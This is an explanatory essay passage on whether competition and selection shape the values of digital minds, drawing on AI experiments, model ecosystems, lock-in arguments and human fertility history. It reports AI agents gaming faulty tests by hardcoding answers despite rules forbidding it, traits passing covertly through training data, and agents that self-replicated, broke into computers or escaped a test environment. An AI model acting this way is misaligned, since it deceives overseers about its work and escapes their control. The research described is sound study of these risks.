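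In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on downloadable models to find out when a teacher's trait passes to its student. They collected 10,000 lists of numbers from each teacher and discarded any that contained anything else. After training the students on these lists, they asked each one 50 questions about favorite animals, 100 times per question. LoRA reduces the computing power needed for training by leaving the original model unchanged and training only a small set of added numbers. The trait passed on best when this set was neither very small nor very large, and the best size depended on the animal. When the researchers retrained the whole model instead, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1.

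Even where the trait passed on, how often it appeared depended heavily on the opening instruction that named the student model. Before training, a model called Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as training, 19.9% when the instruction called it ChatGPT, and 12.9% when there was no instruction. Other students trained with the ChatGPT instruction mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with it, and in 0.9% when the instruction called them Qwen.

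These results suggest that a developer who trains new models on the output of old ones could pass on traits without noticing, and that removing every visible mention of a trait may not prevent this. But traits do not seem to transfer reliably, at least in downloadable models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation also covers OpenAI's models, because the company does not reveal how it retrains them for customers.

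A favorite animal is also very different from a moral conviction. Almost all or almost none of these students favor wolves, depending on a single sentence at the start of the conversation. If more serious values are equally sensitive, whoever writes the opening instruction will influence them more than whoever did the training. The experiment also bears on Hanson's doubt about whether values can be separated from the rest of a mind. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching on the added numbers only where the model read the name "Qwen". At least one small preference was therefore easy to isolate, though a conviction that affects thousands of different decisions might not be.

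### Changes along model family trees

Outside the laboratory, developers already produce long lines of descent by adapting each other's models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people share them. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. The researchers treated each model's published labels and description as its genes, and found that models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did.

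Surprisingly, two models adapted from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. If two children each changed 10 of 100 traits at random, they would differ from each other in about 19 traits but from the parent in only 10. The children must therefore have changed in similar ways. Laufer and colleagues suggest that they were adapting to pressures such as market demand. Models tended to go from supporting many languages to supporting only English, and their documentation shrank to about half the length.

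Licenses are the closest thing in these data to a creator's wishes for its descendants. The Gemma license requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too. But when the license changed between a Gemma model and a model derived from it, the new license was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains that requirement. Across 320,065 cases of inheritance, the license changed in about 15%. If that rate applied at every step and no license ever changed back, 44% of lines would still have the original license after five steps. The type of task a model performs changed more often, in 23% of cases.

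This evidence doesn't measure values directly, since a developer can change a license without changing the model, or change a model's behavior without updating its labels. The study does show that creators quickly lose control of their work when strangers can adapt it, even if they leave written instructions. It also suggests that the changes may not cancel out. If descendants changed at random, a large family of models might keep its original average. But when every adapter wants something similar, all the branches change in the same direction, so the family's size doesn't preserve that average. A firm that keeps its models private avoids this problem but still has to please its customers.

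### Influence between unrelated agents

Minds can also adopt behavior from minds that are neither their creators nor their copies. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated anyway, for example by writing code that just returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Vaid then gave agents access to a file showing their teammates' work. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

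Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one persistent cheater and let each agent see the code of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds of work. A lineage that grew ten percentage points a year faster than the rest of the population would need about 12 years to go from 11% to 30% of the population. Influence can therefore spread behavior much faster than reproduction does, even when digital minds are easy to copy.

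But it is doubtful that the agents' values changed at all. Many reasoned that the team's records suggested the approach was acceptable, so they may only have changed their minds about what the rules allowed. Telling lone agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, with no example to copy. The file also showed agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test.

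The change did not last long, either. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem. The models' weights (the trained numbers that determine how they respond) stayed fixed throughout, so nothing in these experiments could pass to a later generation of models. The cheating could pass on if a company trained its next model on work that its current agents had labeled as accepted. Vaid says it is an open problem whether that would make the cheating permanent.

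In 1994, Hanson discussed ideas that spread from mind to mind instead of from parent to child. He argued that such ideas would not protect a population from selection for long, because a mind's openness to other people's ideas can be inherited. Lineages too easily converted to unproductive ideas would shrink, and more resistant lineages would replace them.

Vaid's comparison of models gives this argument some support, because the models differed greatly in how readily they followed bad examples. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases that included an accepted cheat. Firms can apparently train models to resist their peers' bad examples, although Vaid tested only one of Anthropic's models. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version,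 Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Resistance may therefore depend on the model version and the task as much as on the firm.

A large lineage of identical minds might be especially vulnerable to influence, because an argument or a bad example that converts one copy will probably convert most copies in the same situation. In a varied lineage, any given idea would convert some members but seldom all of them.

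### When values stop changing

So far, the danger for a creator has been that descendants drift away from the creator's values. If technology prevents that drift, the new danger is that the values of whoever is in charge at the time could last almost indefinitely. Writers call this lock-in, a state in which some set of values or institutions becomes extremely hard to displace. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it as a large and lasting drop in uncertainty, after which only a few of the many previously possible outcomes remain likely. A locked-in society could still change a great deal from year to year, as long as it stayed within that range of outcomes.

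Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, retells their main example. In it, one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It builds an AI system whose goal is to enforce the constitution, gives it control of the military and police, and stores copies of it in several places. As the working versions learn and change, officials reload the original and ask it to check that the others are still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle constitutional questions, instead of asking the Supreme Court to guess what they meant.

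Past rulers who wanted to make their values permanent died, and their successors disagreed with them. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A ruler who could design citizens would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support the regime. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could remove their own capacity for doubt, and others might do something similar to prove their loyalty to a party.

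A society could lock in its present moral mistakes without a dictator, and without anyone intending to, if every generation makes sure that the next one shares its convictions. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If so, the imperfect copying of values from one generation to the next has been useful, because it gave each generation a chance to notice what the last one got wrong.

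Perfect fidelity would stop values from changing within a lineage, but it would speed up selection between lineages, because the fastest-growing one would no longer lose any of its new minds to other values. To stay ahead, the early winners would also need something that fixes their share of resources. MacAskill's main example is the settlement of space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could hold them indefinitely. Auctioning them would favor whoever was richest at the time, while letting claimants keep whatever they reached first would favor the most powerful. Selection before that point would matter a great deal, because it would determine who could claim them.

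The early winners could secure lasting power in stages, without having a permanent solution at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough from one stage to the next. If each stage carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

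These plans are weakest where they assume that storing a mind exactly lets people know what it will do. Vaid's agents had identical weights whether they worked alone or in teams, but their behavior changed completely when a file showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An AI system that guards a constitution for centuries will meet many situations that its designers never imagined. Reloading the original shows only how it responds to the officials' description of a new situation, which they may have reasons to slant. Designers might reduce this problem by testing their system in far more varied circumstances than Vaid's agents faced, but nobody has shown that they could eliminate it.

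Some people who take lock-in seriously still think the case for it is incomplete. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill isn't confident that the relevant events will happen either. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

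Creators who suspect that some of their own convictions are mistaken might not want their descendants to keep all of their values. They could instead pass on a method for revising values, such as a commitment to open debate, and accept that those descendants may reach conclusions the creators would dislike. By the measures used so far, such a lineage would seem to be losing members, and it could shrink relative to rivals whose descendants never question their values.

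## Minds that value only expansion

Reconsidering one's values, leisure, art and kindness to strangers all take time and compute that could go into making more minds. A mind that put everything into growth might therefore displace minds that kept these activities. This is the most extreme form of the replicator version of the selection argument, and it holds only if caring about anything besides growth is a handicap.

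### Living well or multiplying

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) contrasts two kinds of agents. "Eudaemonic" agents are conscious and enjoy things such as humor, games, love and philosophy for their own sake. Fitness-maximizers do whatever leaves the most copies of themselves. Humans are eudaemonic, but Bostrom thinks this may be a temporary accident. Human tastes evolved because they helped people leave descendants, but technology has changed which behaviors do that. For example, a man who wanted as many children as possible would now donate to every sperm bank he could, but hardly any men do. Selection would take many generations to correct this mismatch in humans, but it could act much faster on emulations, which could copy themselves almost instantly.

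Evolution's long record of producing richer minds is also weak evidence that it will continue to do so. Bostrom points out that if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers could exist only on the remaining 0.1%, and they would still look back on a history of success.

In one of his two scenarios, the winners are conscious but do nothing except drab, repetitive work that slightly improves some measure of output. In the other, consciousness disappears. An emulation that needs its accounts done deletes its own knowledge of arithmetic and rents a standard arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module, and then an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking are slowly outcompeted by more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy may consist of modules and vast assemblies of them, some far cleverer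 than any human, with nobody in it who can enjoy anything.

Bostrom expects that the right kind of silicon machine could be conscious, but in his scenario machines of that kind disappear. He allows that modules might have to fit each other so closely that the most efficient combination would be about as complex as a human mind, but he sees no compelling reason to count on this.

Current AI design gives the outsourcing scenario some support. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's observation that a single AI system may start up dozens of specialized models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Boudry finds this reassuring because a loose collection of models has no drives of its own, but a world run entirely by such collections would be close to what Bostrom feared.

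Eudaemonic agents could die out after losing their resources, or survive as a shrinking fraction of the population. Suppose fitness-maximizers start with 1% of all wealth and grow by 10% a year, while eudaemonic agents spend a fifth of their returns on living well and grow by 8%. With yearly compounding, the two groups are equally rich after about 250 years. The eudaemonic agents' share of wealth has fallen from 99% to half, but they are more than 200 million times richer than when they started. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rest of the space, sunlight and matter could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the fitness-maximizers would go on respecting their neighbors' property.

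### Postponing the good life

The eudaemonic agents in this example fall behind only because they spend a fifth of their returns right away. A music lover could instead expand as fast as any fitness-maximizer and build the concert halls once the competition was over. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) names this idea and states it most clearly. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much. They could decide later how to use that influence.

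Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. In an argument that Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, the humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group does whatever the AI does. All 100 competitors are then in the same position, so each should expect to end up with about the same amount, and humans should keep about 99% of the total. The AI's strange goals give it no advantage, because gathering resources works the same way whatever the resources are for.

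Christiano treats the assumption as a useful approximation, not as strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most obvious is that people care about the present. If the AI devoted everything to the future and humans devoted only a tenth of what they had, the AI would get about 9% of the influence over the future instead of 1%.

He regards this as a one-time loss, which is correct if humans set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it to grow untouched. But if they consume nine tenths of their income every year, the loss compounds. With a 10% return, their wealth would grow by 1% a year and the AI's by 10%, so the AI would own half of everything after about 54 years.

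Postponement also has to end at some point to be worthwhile. If the music lover stops expanding to build concert halls while rivals are still racing, the rivals pull ahead from that day on. If the music lover never dares to stop, the result is the same as if a fitness-maximizer had been there all along. Strategy-stealing therefore works best if the competition ends, for example when every owner's holdings are secure and nobody can gain by growing faster.

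A long wait could also change the values of the minds that are waiting. Competition may favor minds that come to value money, power and growth for their own sake, because they are never tempted to stop expanding. Carlsmith describes this as a gradient, so the danger exists even if no mind starts out valuing only expansion. For example, a lineage could start out wanting money to buy music and, over many rounds of copying, drift towards wanting the money itself.

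### Races that only some want to stop

Competition can destroy value even when nobody's goals give them an advantage. Suppose two powers each have 100 units of compute and devote 30 to weapons, though they would be equally safe if each devoted only 10. An agreement to do so would free 20 units for each of them. Similarly, everyone in a race to colonize space might waste fuel because everyone else does. Carlsmith thinks writers too often confuse such races with failures of strategy-stealing. He is fairly optimistic that better technology for making and checking promises will help to end these races, since all the participants want that.

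A "locust-like" mind values growth and consumption in themselves, so it has no reason to sign an agreement limiting them. It likes building weapons and burning fuel. Carlsmith imagines a civilization that burns up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even a mind that only wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would refuse, because burning the galaxy would leave nothing there to make paperclips from. Strategy-stealing, or copying a rival's strategy, fails here because anyone who wants to use the galaxy can't copy a strategy that destroys it.

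The value of a 1% speed advantage depends on how property works in space. If two fleets leave from the same place and territory belongs to whoever arrives first, the faster fleet gets everything beyond the starting point. If they travel toward each other and each can defend what it reaches, the faster fleet gets only about 50.2% of the distance between their starting points. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defense would be easier than attack in space. On that estimate, leaving locust-like minds completely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about space warfare, and nobody has experience of it.

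Other advantages could matter well before anyone reaches another galaxy. A mind with no moral constraints can lie, cheat and steal when that helps it. It can also use methods that involve exploitation or suffering, which a kinder rival would reject even if they worked. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have done well for about a century, but this is very little evidence about which possible political system is most competitive.

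Some threats are also hard for decent agents to copy. Christiano describes a world in which a group with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The other 99% can't make the same threat back, because they want the world to survive. Minds that need to protect fragile biological humans have another weakness, since a rival could threaten to release a plague.

Skipping moral reflection also saves resources. Suppose one lineage earns a 10% annual return and spends a twentieth of its income checking its plans for moral mistakes, while another earns the same return and does no checking. The second lineage grows half a percentage point faster each year, so if it starts at 1% of the first one's size, it catches up in about 1,010 years. With a 100% return, it catches up in about 180 years. But checking might also prevent wasteful errors unrelated to morality.

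Carlsmith admits that his case against strategy-stealing is slightly unfair, because he can choose the rival from all possible value systems. It would be surprising if none of them had any advantage over good values, but the ones that do may never appear. There may also be no single most competitive kind of mind. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Similarly, values that do well while territory is unclaimed may do badly once it has all been claimed.

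### Whether competition ever stops shaping values

Hanson expects values to converge on reproduction even if no minds start out locust-like. In *On Evolved Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that evolution has so far given humans a jumble of poorly understood habits and desires that helped their ancestors reproduce. A mind that knew it wanted more descendants, and could reason about how to get them, would cope better with new and varied surroundings. He predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants will simply value having more descendants.

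Laws would change how minds pursued expansion, but expansion would remain their goal. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favor minds that were good at influencing that government. If crowds punished people who broke their norms, selection would favor minds that pleased crowds. Hanson makes the same prediction for teams or whole communities that reproduce as units.

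Hanson applies this reasoning to public-spirited acts such as building a bridge. Suppose a lineage owns 10 of the world's 100 units of wealth and spends one on a bridge that makes everybody 20% richer. The lineage's wealth grows to 10.8 units, but everyone else's grows from 90 to 108, so the lineage's share falls from 10% to about 9.1%. If it spends a tenth of its wealth this way ten times, its share falls to 3.7%. Hanson asks whether civilization is better off with more bridges today if this leaves fewer bridge builders later.

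The lineage loses share because it gives the benefit away. If it charged a toll, or built the bridge where mostly its own members would use it, it could keep or increase its share. Selection would still allow many useful projects, but it would work against paying for things that rivals use for free. An agreement to split the cost of the bridge in proportion to wealth would leave all shares unchanged, so the argument is weaker where lineages can make and enforce such deals.

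Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this outcome is for a strong civilization-wide government to stop evolution, but he considers the drawbacks too great. In a later addition to the post, he allows that there may be many equilibria, and that maximizing reproduction might also serve other values in some of them. He doubts anyone could maintain the right conditions for long.

Writers on online forums have debated this issue by asking whether values and competition will "decouple". Some argue that if every mind can adopt its rivals' best methods and build successors that share its values perfectly, competition will no longer favor some values over others, and the mix of values at that moment will last. Skeptics reply that some minds can produce acceptable successors more easily than others. A mind that wants its successors to care about justice has to test each new design for that, whereas a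 mind that only wants its successors to be powerful can try out designs recklessly.

Suppose a lineage that tests every successor thoroughly grows by 8% a year and loses 1% of its new minds to other values. Its loyal members increase by 7.9% a year. A lineage that tests lightly grows by 10% and loses 10% of its new minds, so its loyal members increase by 9%. A lineage that tests nothing grows by 11% but loses 40% of its new minds, so its loyal members increase by only 6.6%. Selection favors light testing in this case. Values would keep changing slightly in each generation, so selection would always have new variation to act on.

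A lineage that does not care what its successors value can skip testing, but its indifference is itself a value that successors may not share. If 40% of the new minds turn out to care about justice, the number of indifferent minds also grows by only 6.6%, not the full 11%. Indifference spreads only if it passes on reliably, which may be easier for such a simple attitude than for a complicated moral outlook, though nobody has shown this for real digital minds. Selection on values would stop completely only if minds could pass on their values perfectly using almost no resources, so some continued selection seems more likely than none. That selection could be weak, and it would not have to lead to minds that value only growth.

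### Design, demand or accident

People could create expansion-only minds on purpose. Bostrom assumes that at least some people alive today, if they were emulations, would make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to do so. An army might also breed ruthless machines through a contest. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry retells a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside a walled park. The winners get to produce more robots like themselves, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

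Market demand might produce similar minds without anyone intending it. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection favors AIs over humans. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their differences, and those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. AI systems arguably meet all three, since models differ, companies build new models from old ones, and the successful ones stay on the market. Hendrycks expects rival firms and governments to hand more and more decisions to the AI agents that work best. He thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality.

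Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders made most dogs gentle by rarely letting those that attacked people breed. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, but much less so when someone plans which animals reproduce. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because many choose their own mates, while AI models are fully domesticated, because companies decide which ones to build and release. They add in *The Selfish Machine* that AI developers borrow ideas across lineages and make large, planned changes. Both practices leave less room for the slow accumulation of small inherited differences that natural selection needs.

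They also deny that fierce competition between firms makes products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe airlines. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Public fear of radiation also pushed the nuclear industry to become safer.

The airline example works because the customers are on the plane and share the risk of a crash. It applies less well to an agent that enriches its owner at other people's expense, since the owner may be satisfied with it. Boudry concedes that breeders selected some dogs for aggression towards other animals but not towards their guardians, and that a state might want robots that kill only the targets it chooses. The domestication argument is therefore strong against the fear that buyers will demand AI systems that betray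 them, but much weaker against the possibility that owners who want to expand will demand, and get, obedient minds that expand on their behalf.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the dispute in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, adds in its account of their work that such systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

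*Reply to Boudry* (Müller et al., 2026) also argues that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves. If a model does something catastrophic once in every million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If customers then give the model a billion tasks, it will cause about a thousand catastrophes. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by outward behavior for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. That is true, but a company can sell a million exact copies of a model with an undetected flaw, which no breeder has done with a dog.

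Boudry's deeper objection is that today's models have nothing to be selfish about. A moth with deceptive wing markings leaves more offspring if the deception works, but a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, such a model shows only the appearance of deception. This seems too quick, because developers keep the kinds of models that customers prefer and may train new models on the output of old ones. A habit of misleading people could therefore affect which models have successors, and it might spread without any model aiming to spread it.

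Minds that value only expansion could also arise if AI systems began to reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into vulnerable computers to make the copies. Commenters on Boudry's essay pointed to a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. For such systems to evolve, their copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete over many generations. But escaping and copying already remove the main safeguard in the domestication argument, which is that humans decide what reproduces.

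Both sides agree that this would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he notes that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He is somewhat reassured that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly. People might also use domesticated AI systems to hunt the feral ones. Deliberate design and market demand still seem the more likely routes in the near future, because they don't require an AI to escape and its owners can fund them.

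### What might survive because it is useful

Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" because it suggests mindless pests, whereas these minds would have to build spaceships, solve unfamiliar problems and keep learning. A listener at his talk objected that a simple self-spreading blight might consume a galaxy just as well. Carlsmith granted that this was possible but thought that competition with intelligent rivals would usually favor intelligence. Of the traits people value, intelligence and knowledge are therefore the most likely to survive hard competition.

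Consciousness might survive too, if it comes with any mind that can examine itself and model its place in the world. Carlsmith argues in *Consciousness and Competition* that the material would not matter if two brains ran the same computation. He imagines discovering that your brain is a computer made of gold and swapping its parts one by one for silver. You would behave as before and still report being conscious, because no step in the computation depends on the parts being gold. This suggests that machines could be conscious, but it doesn't show that the most efficient ones would be. If Bostrom is right about outsourcing, the winning systems might have no part that examines the whole system.

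The prospects for happiness are harder to judge. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns against assuming that an emulated worker would feel as miserable as we would if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. A worker selected for such a life might enjoy it. But a mind can pursue its goals relentlessly without pleasure, and Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure than about consciousness. He also takes seriously the possibility that the most competitive methods would involve great suffering, which would make such a world worse than an empty one.

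Some form of cooperation would probably last because it is useful. Lineages that kept their bargains could trade and form alliances, while those that cheated everybody might run out of partners. But a lineage that cooperates only for these benefits has no reason to help anyone who has nothing to offer and can't retaliate, so concern for the weak would be among the first values to disappear. Selection for useful traits can also produce beauty, as with the gazelle, which evolved for speed and has a shape people admire. But Carlsmith doesn't find missiles very beautiful, and a mind that cared only about results would not add ornament for its own sake.

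Bostrom considers whether digital minds might keep art and play as a way to advertise their quality. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and people may have evolved to sing, joke and dance partly for similar reasons. He is skeptical because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which emulations wouldn't need, and because they might have more efficient ways to prove their quality. A bank judges a customer's wealth by account statements rather than by the customer's watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Some extravagant displays also aren't worth having, such as the public destruction of great quantities of wealth by rival chiefs in the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest.

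An expansionist world might at least be varied, because endless competition could produce a shifting ecosystem of strategies. This would avoid the sameness that people often dislike in the prospect of a universe full of paperclips. Carlsmith compares such a world to nature, which some people love and others consider full of misery. A listener suggested markets as a more hopeful comparison, since they reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to demand in proportion to wealth. If expansionist minds had most of the money, companies would mostly sell them what they needed to expand.

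Hanson sounds fairly relaxed about strange descendants. Anyone who thinks it is good for existing minds to get whatever they want could approve of a world full of minds that value only expansion and achieve it. People who value particular things, such as friendship or the relief of suffering, have much more to lose. Carlsmith concludes that unlimited competition is plausibly bad enough that nobody should simply let it happen, even though trying to control it is dangerous.

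A mixed population might be better for eudaemonic agents than having the world to themselves. Bostrom suggests that property-owning robots with no feelings could increase total resources while reducing everyone else's share. If eudaemonic agents went from owning everything to owning a tenth of an economy 20 times as large, and the robots let them keep that share, they would have twice as much to live on.

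## What human fertility and wealth show

Nobody has watched a population of digital minds long enough to see whose values spread, but human families have competed for land and money for centuries, and many left records. Historians can use those records to check whether people with more resources had more descendants, and whether their values became more common as a result.

### The wills of English men

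The economic historian Gregory Clark argued that in England before 1800, the rich left more descendants than the poor. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, used men's wills from 1585 to 1638 to compare each man's wealth with his number of surviving children. The richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest, with an average of about two sons compared with one. Clark thinks the rich had this advantage from 1250 to 1800.

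A group that doubles every 30-year generation relative to the rest of the population grows about 2.3 percentage points a year faster. If every child stayed in the group, it would go from 1% of the population to half in about 200 years. But there were too few large farms and prosperous shops for all the children of the rich to stay rich, and many younger sons ended up poorer than their fathers. The descendants of the rich gradually filled the lower ranks of society, bringing whatever they had learned at home.

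Wills give an incomplete picture of who reproduced, because the poor were less likely to write them. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, also counted people who never married or had no children, and found that the middle class had the reproductive advantage. If they are right, moderate wealth did more than great wealth to help people leave descendants. This fits poorly with the owner version of the selection argument, in which the values of the very richest should spread fastest.

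### From more children to different attitudes

In his book *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark argued that centuries of this selection helped cause the Industrial Revolution. In *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe*, he describes the selection as favoring "the culture, and perhaps even the genes" of people oriented towards economic success. His argument is similar to the selection argument about digital minds, with thrift and diligence as the values that spread.

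The evidence for this step is much weaker. *A Review of Gregory Clark’s “A Farewell to Alms”* (2019) accepts that the rich had more children but rejects the theory built on it. An obvious problem is that wills record a man's property and children but not his attitudes. Attitudes can't be reliably inferred from wealth, since many thrifty men died poor and many careless men inherited estates.

This greatly affects the speed of selection. Suppose rich men leave four surviving children and poor men leave two, and that 60% of thrifty men become rich, compared with 50% of other men. Thrifty men then average 3.2 surviving children and other men average 3, a difference of only 7%, even though rich men leave twice as many as poor men. Even if every child copied his father, thrift would take about 34 generations, or a thousand years, to spread from 10% of men to half. In the 550 years that Clark considers,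 it would reach only about 27%.

Children do not all copy their fathers, either. With a 7% advantage, thrift would disappear if more than about one child in 16 dropped it and nobody else took it up. Clark could reply that the link between attitudes and wealth was stronger than in this example, or that parents passed on thrift very reliably, but the wills do not show whether either is true. People may also have learned thrift from employers, neighbors and sermons, so it could have become common by 1800 even without differences in family size.

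Clark himself also asks whether the growth of large towns in northern Europe by the seventeenth century might have reversed the process and favored the poorest. If towns were deadlier than villages and the rich tended to live in them, the rich could have had fewer surviving children than the poor.

### When the rich began to have fewer children

In most places, the rich have since lost any reproductive advantage they once had. Among English couples who married in the 1850s and 1860s, family size hardly differed by class. Births then fell steeply among couples who married from the 1890s onwards. Demographers call the general change from large families to small ones the demographic transition.

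Poorer countries went through a similar change later. In *Differential Fertility, Human Capital, and Development*, Vogl (2013) used surveys from 48 developing countries and found that before 1960, children with many siblings tended to have richer parents and get more schooling. By the end of the century, both patterns had reversed. Vogl attributes half of this reversal to rising education among parents, and finds no connection with changes in GDP, women's work or health. His explanation is that as skills became more valuable, parents who could afford it began to spend more on each child instead of having more children.

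Some biologists have wondered whether small families are a long-term strategy. A couple might have two well-educated children so as to have more great-grandchildren. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, points out that such families would have to turn their advantage into extra descendants at some point, and says nobody has found evidence that they do. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that small families had fewer descendants, though those descendants had higher social positions.

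One family can grow much larger than another without becoming any richer. For example, two families might each start with 100 units of wealth and divide it equally among their children in every generation. One has two children per generation and the other has five. If marriage and new earnings are ignored, after three generations the small family has 8 members with 12.5 units each, and the large one has 125 members with 0.8 units each. Both families still have 100 units in total, but the large one has far more people to hold its convictions, and each of them has far less wealth to act on them.

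The reversal is therefore evidence against one premise of the selection argument, that people who can afford to replicate will do so. Rich people today could easily pay for ten children, but hardly any want that many. Colleran describes how this preference might spread when people postpone or avoid having children to compete for prestigious positions, and others imitate them because they are successful. Resources still limit how many descendants someone can have, but within that limit the desire for descendants has come to matter more. Human experience since the transition fits the replicator version of the argument better than the owner version.

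### The Amish and Hanson's forecast

A few religious groups still have very large families. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, numbered about 421,200 in June 2026, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. Very few outsiders join the church, but Amish families average five or more children, and at least 85% of those children join as young adults.

The Young Center states that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, which fits the long-run record. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* puts the population at 177,910 in 2000 and 410,955 in 2025, which implies a doubling time of 21 years. Growth in the latest year was only 2.5%, which would mean doubling every 28 years, but one year's estimate could easily be off. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, warned that people often repeat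 a doubling time without giving its source, and that some estimates count church districts instead of people. The number of districts grew by 5.5% in the latest year, which would mean doubling every 13 years instead of 28.

The Amish grew from about 5,000 people in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, even though a substantial share of their children leave, according to a comment on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*. These departures may make later generations more likely to stay, because those who leave don't pass on any inherited inclination to leave to the next Amish generation.

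The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, have also doubled in number about every 20 years for over a century, according to Hanson's *Four Culture Fixes*. The Hutterites, who share property in farming colonies, were famous among demographers for averaging about ten children per family in the mid-twentieth century. Their families have since become much smaller, so even a close-knit religious community can lose its high fertility.

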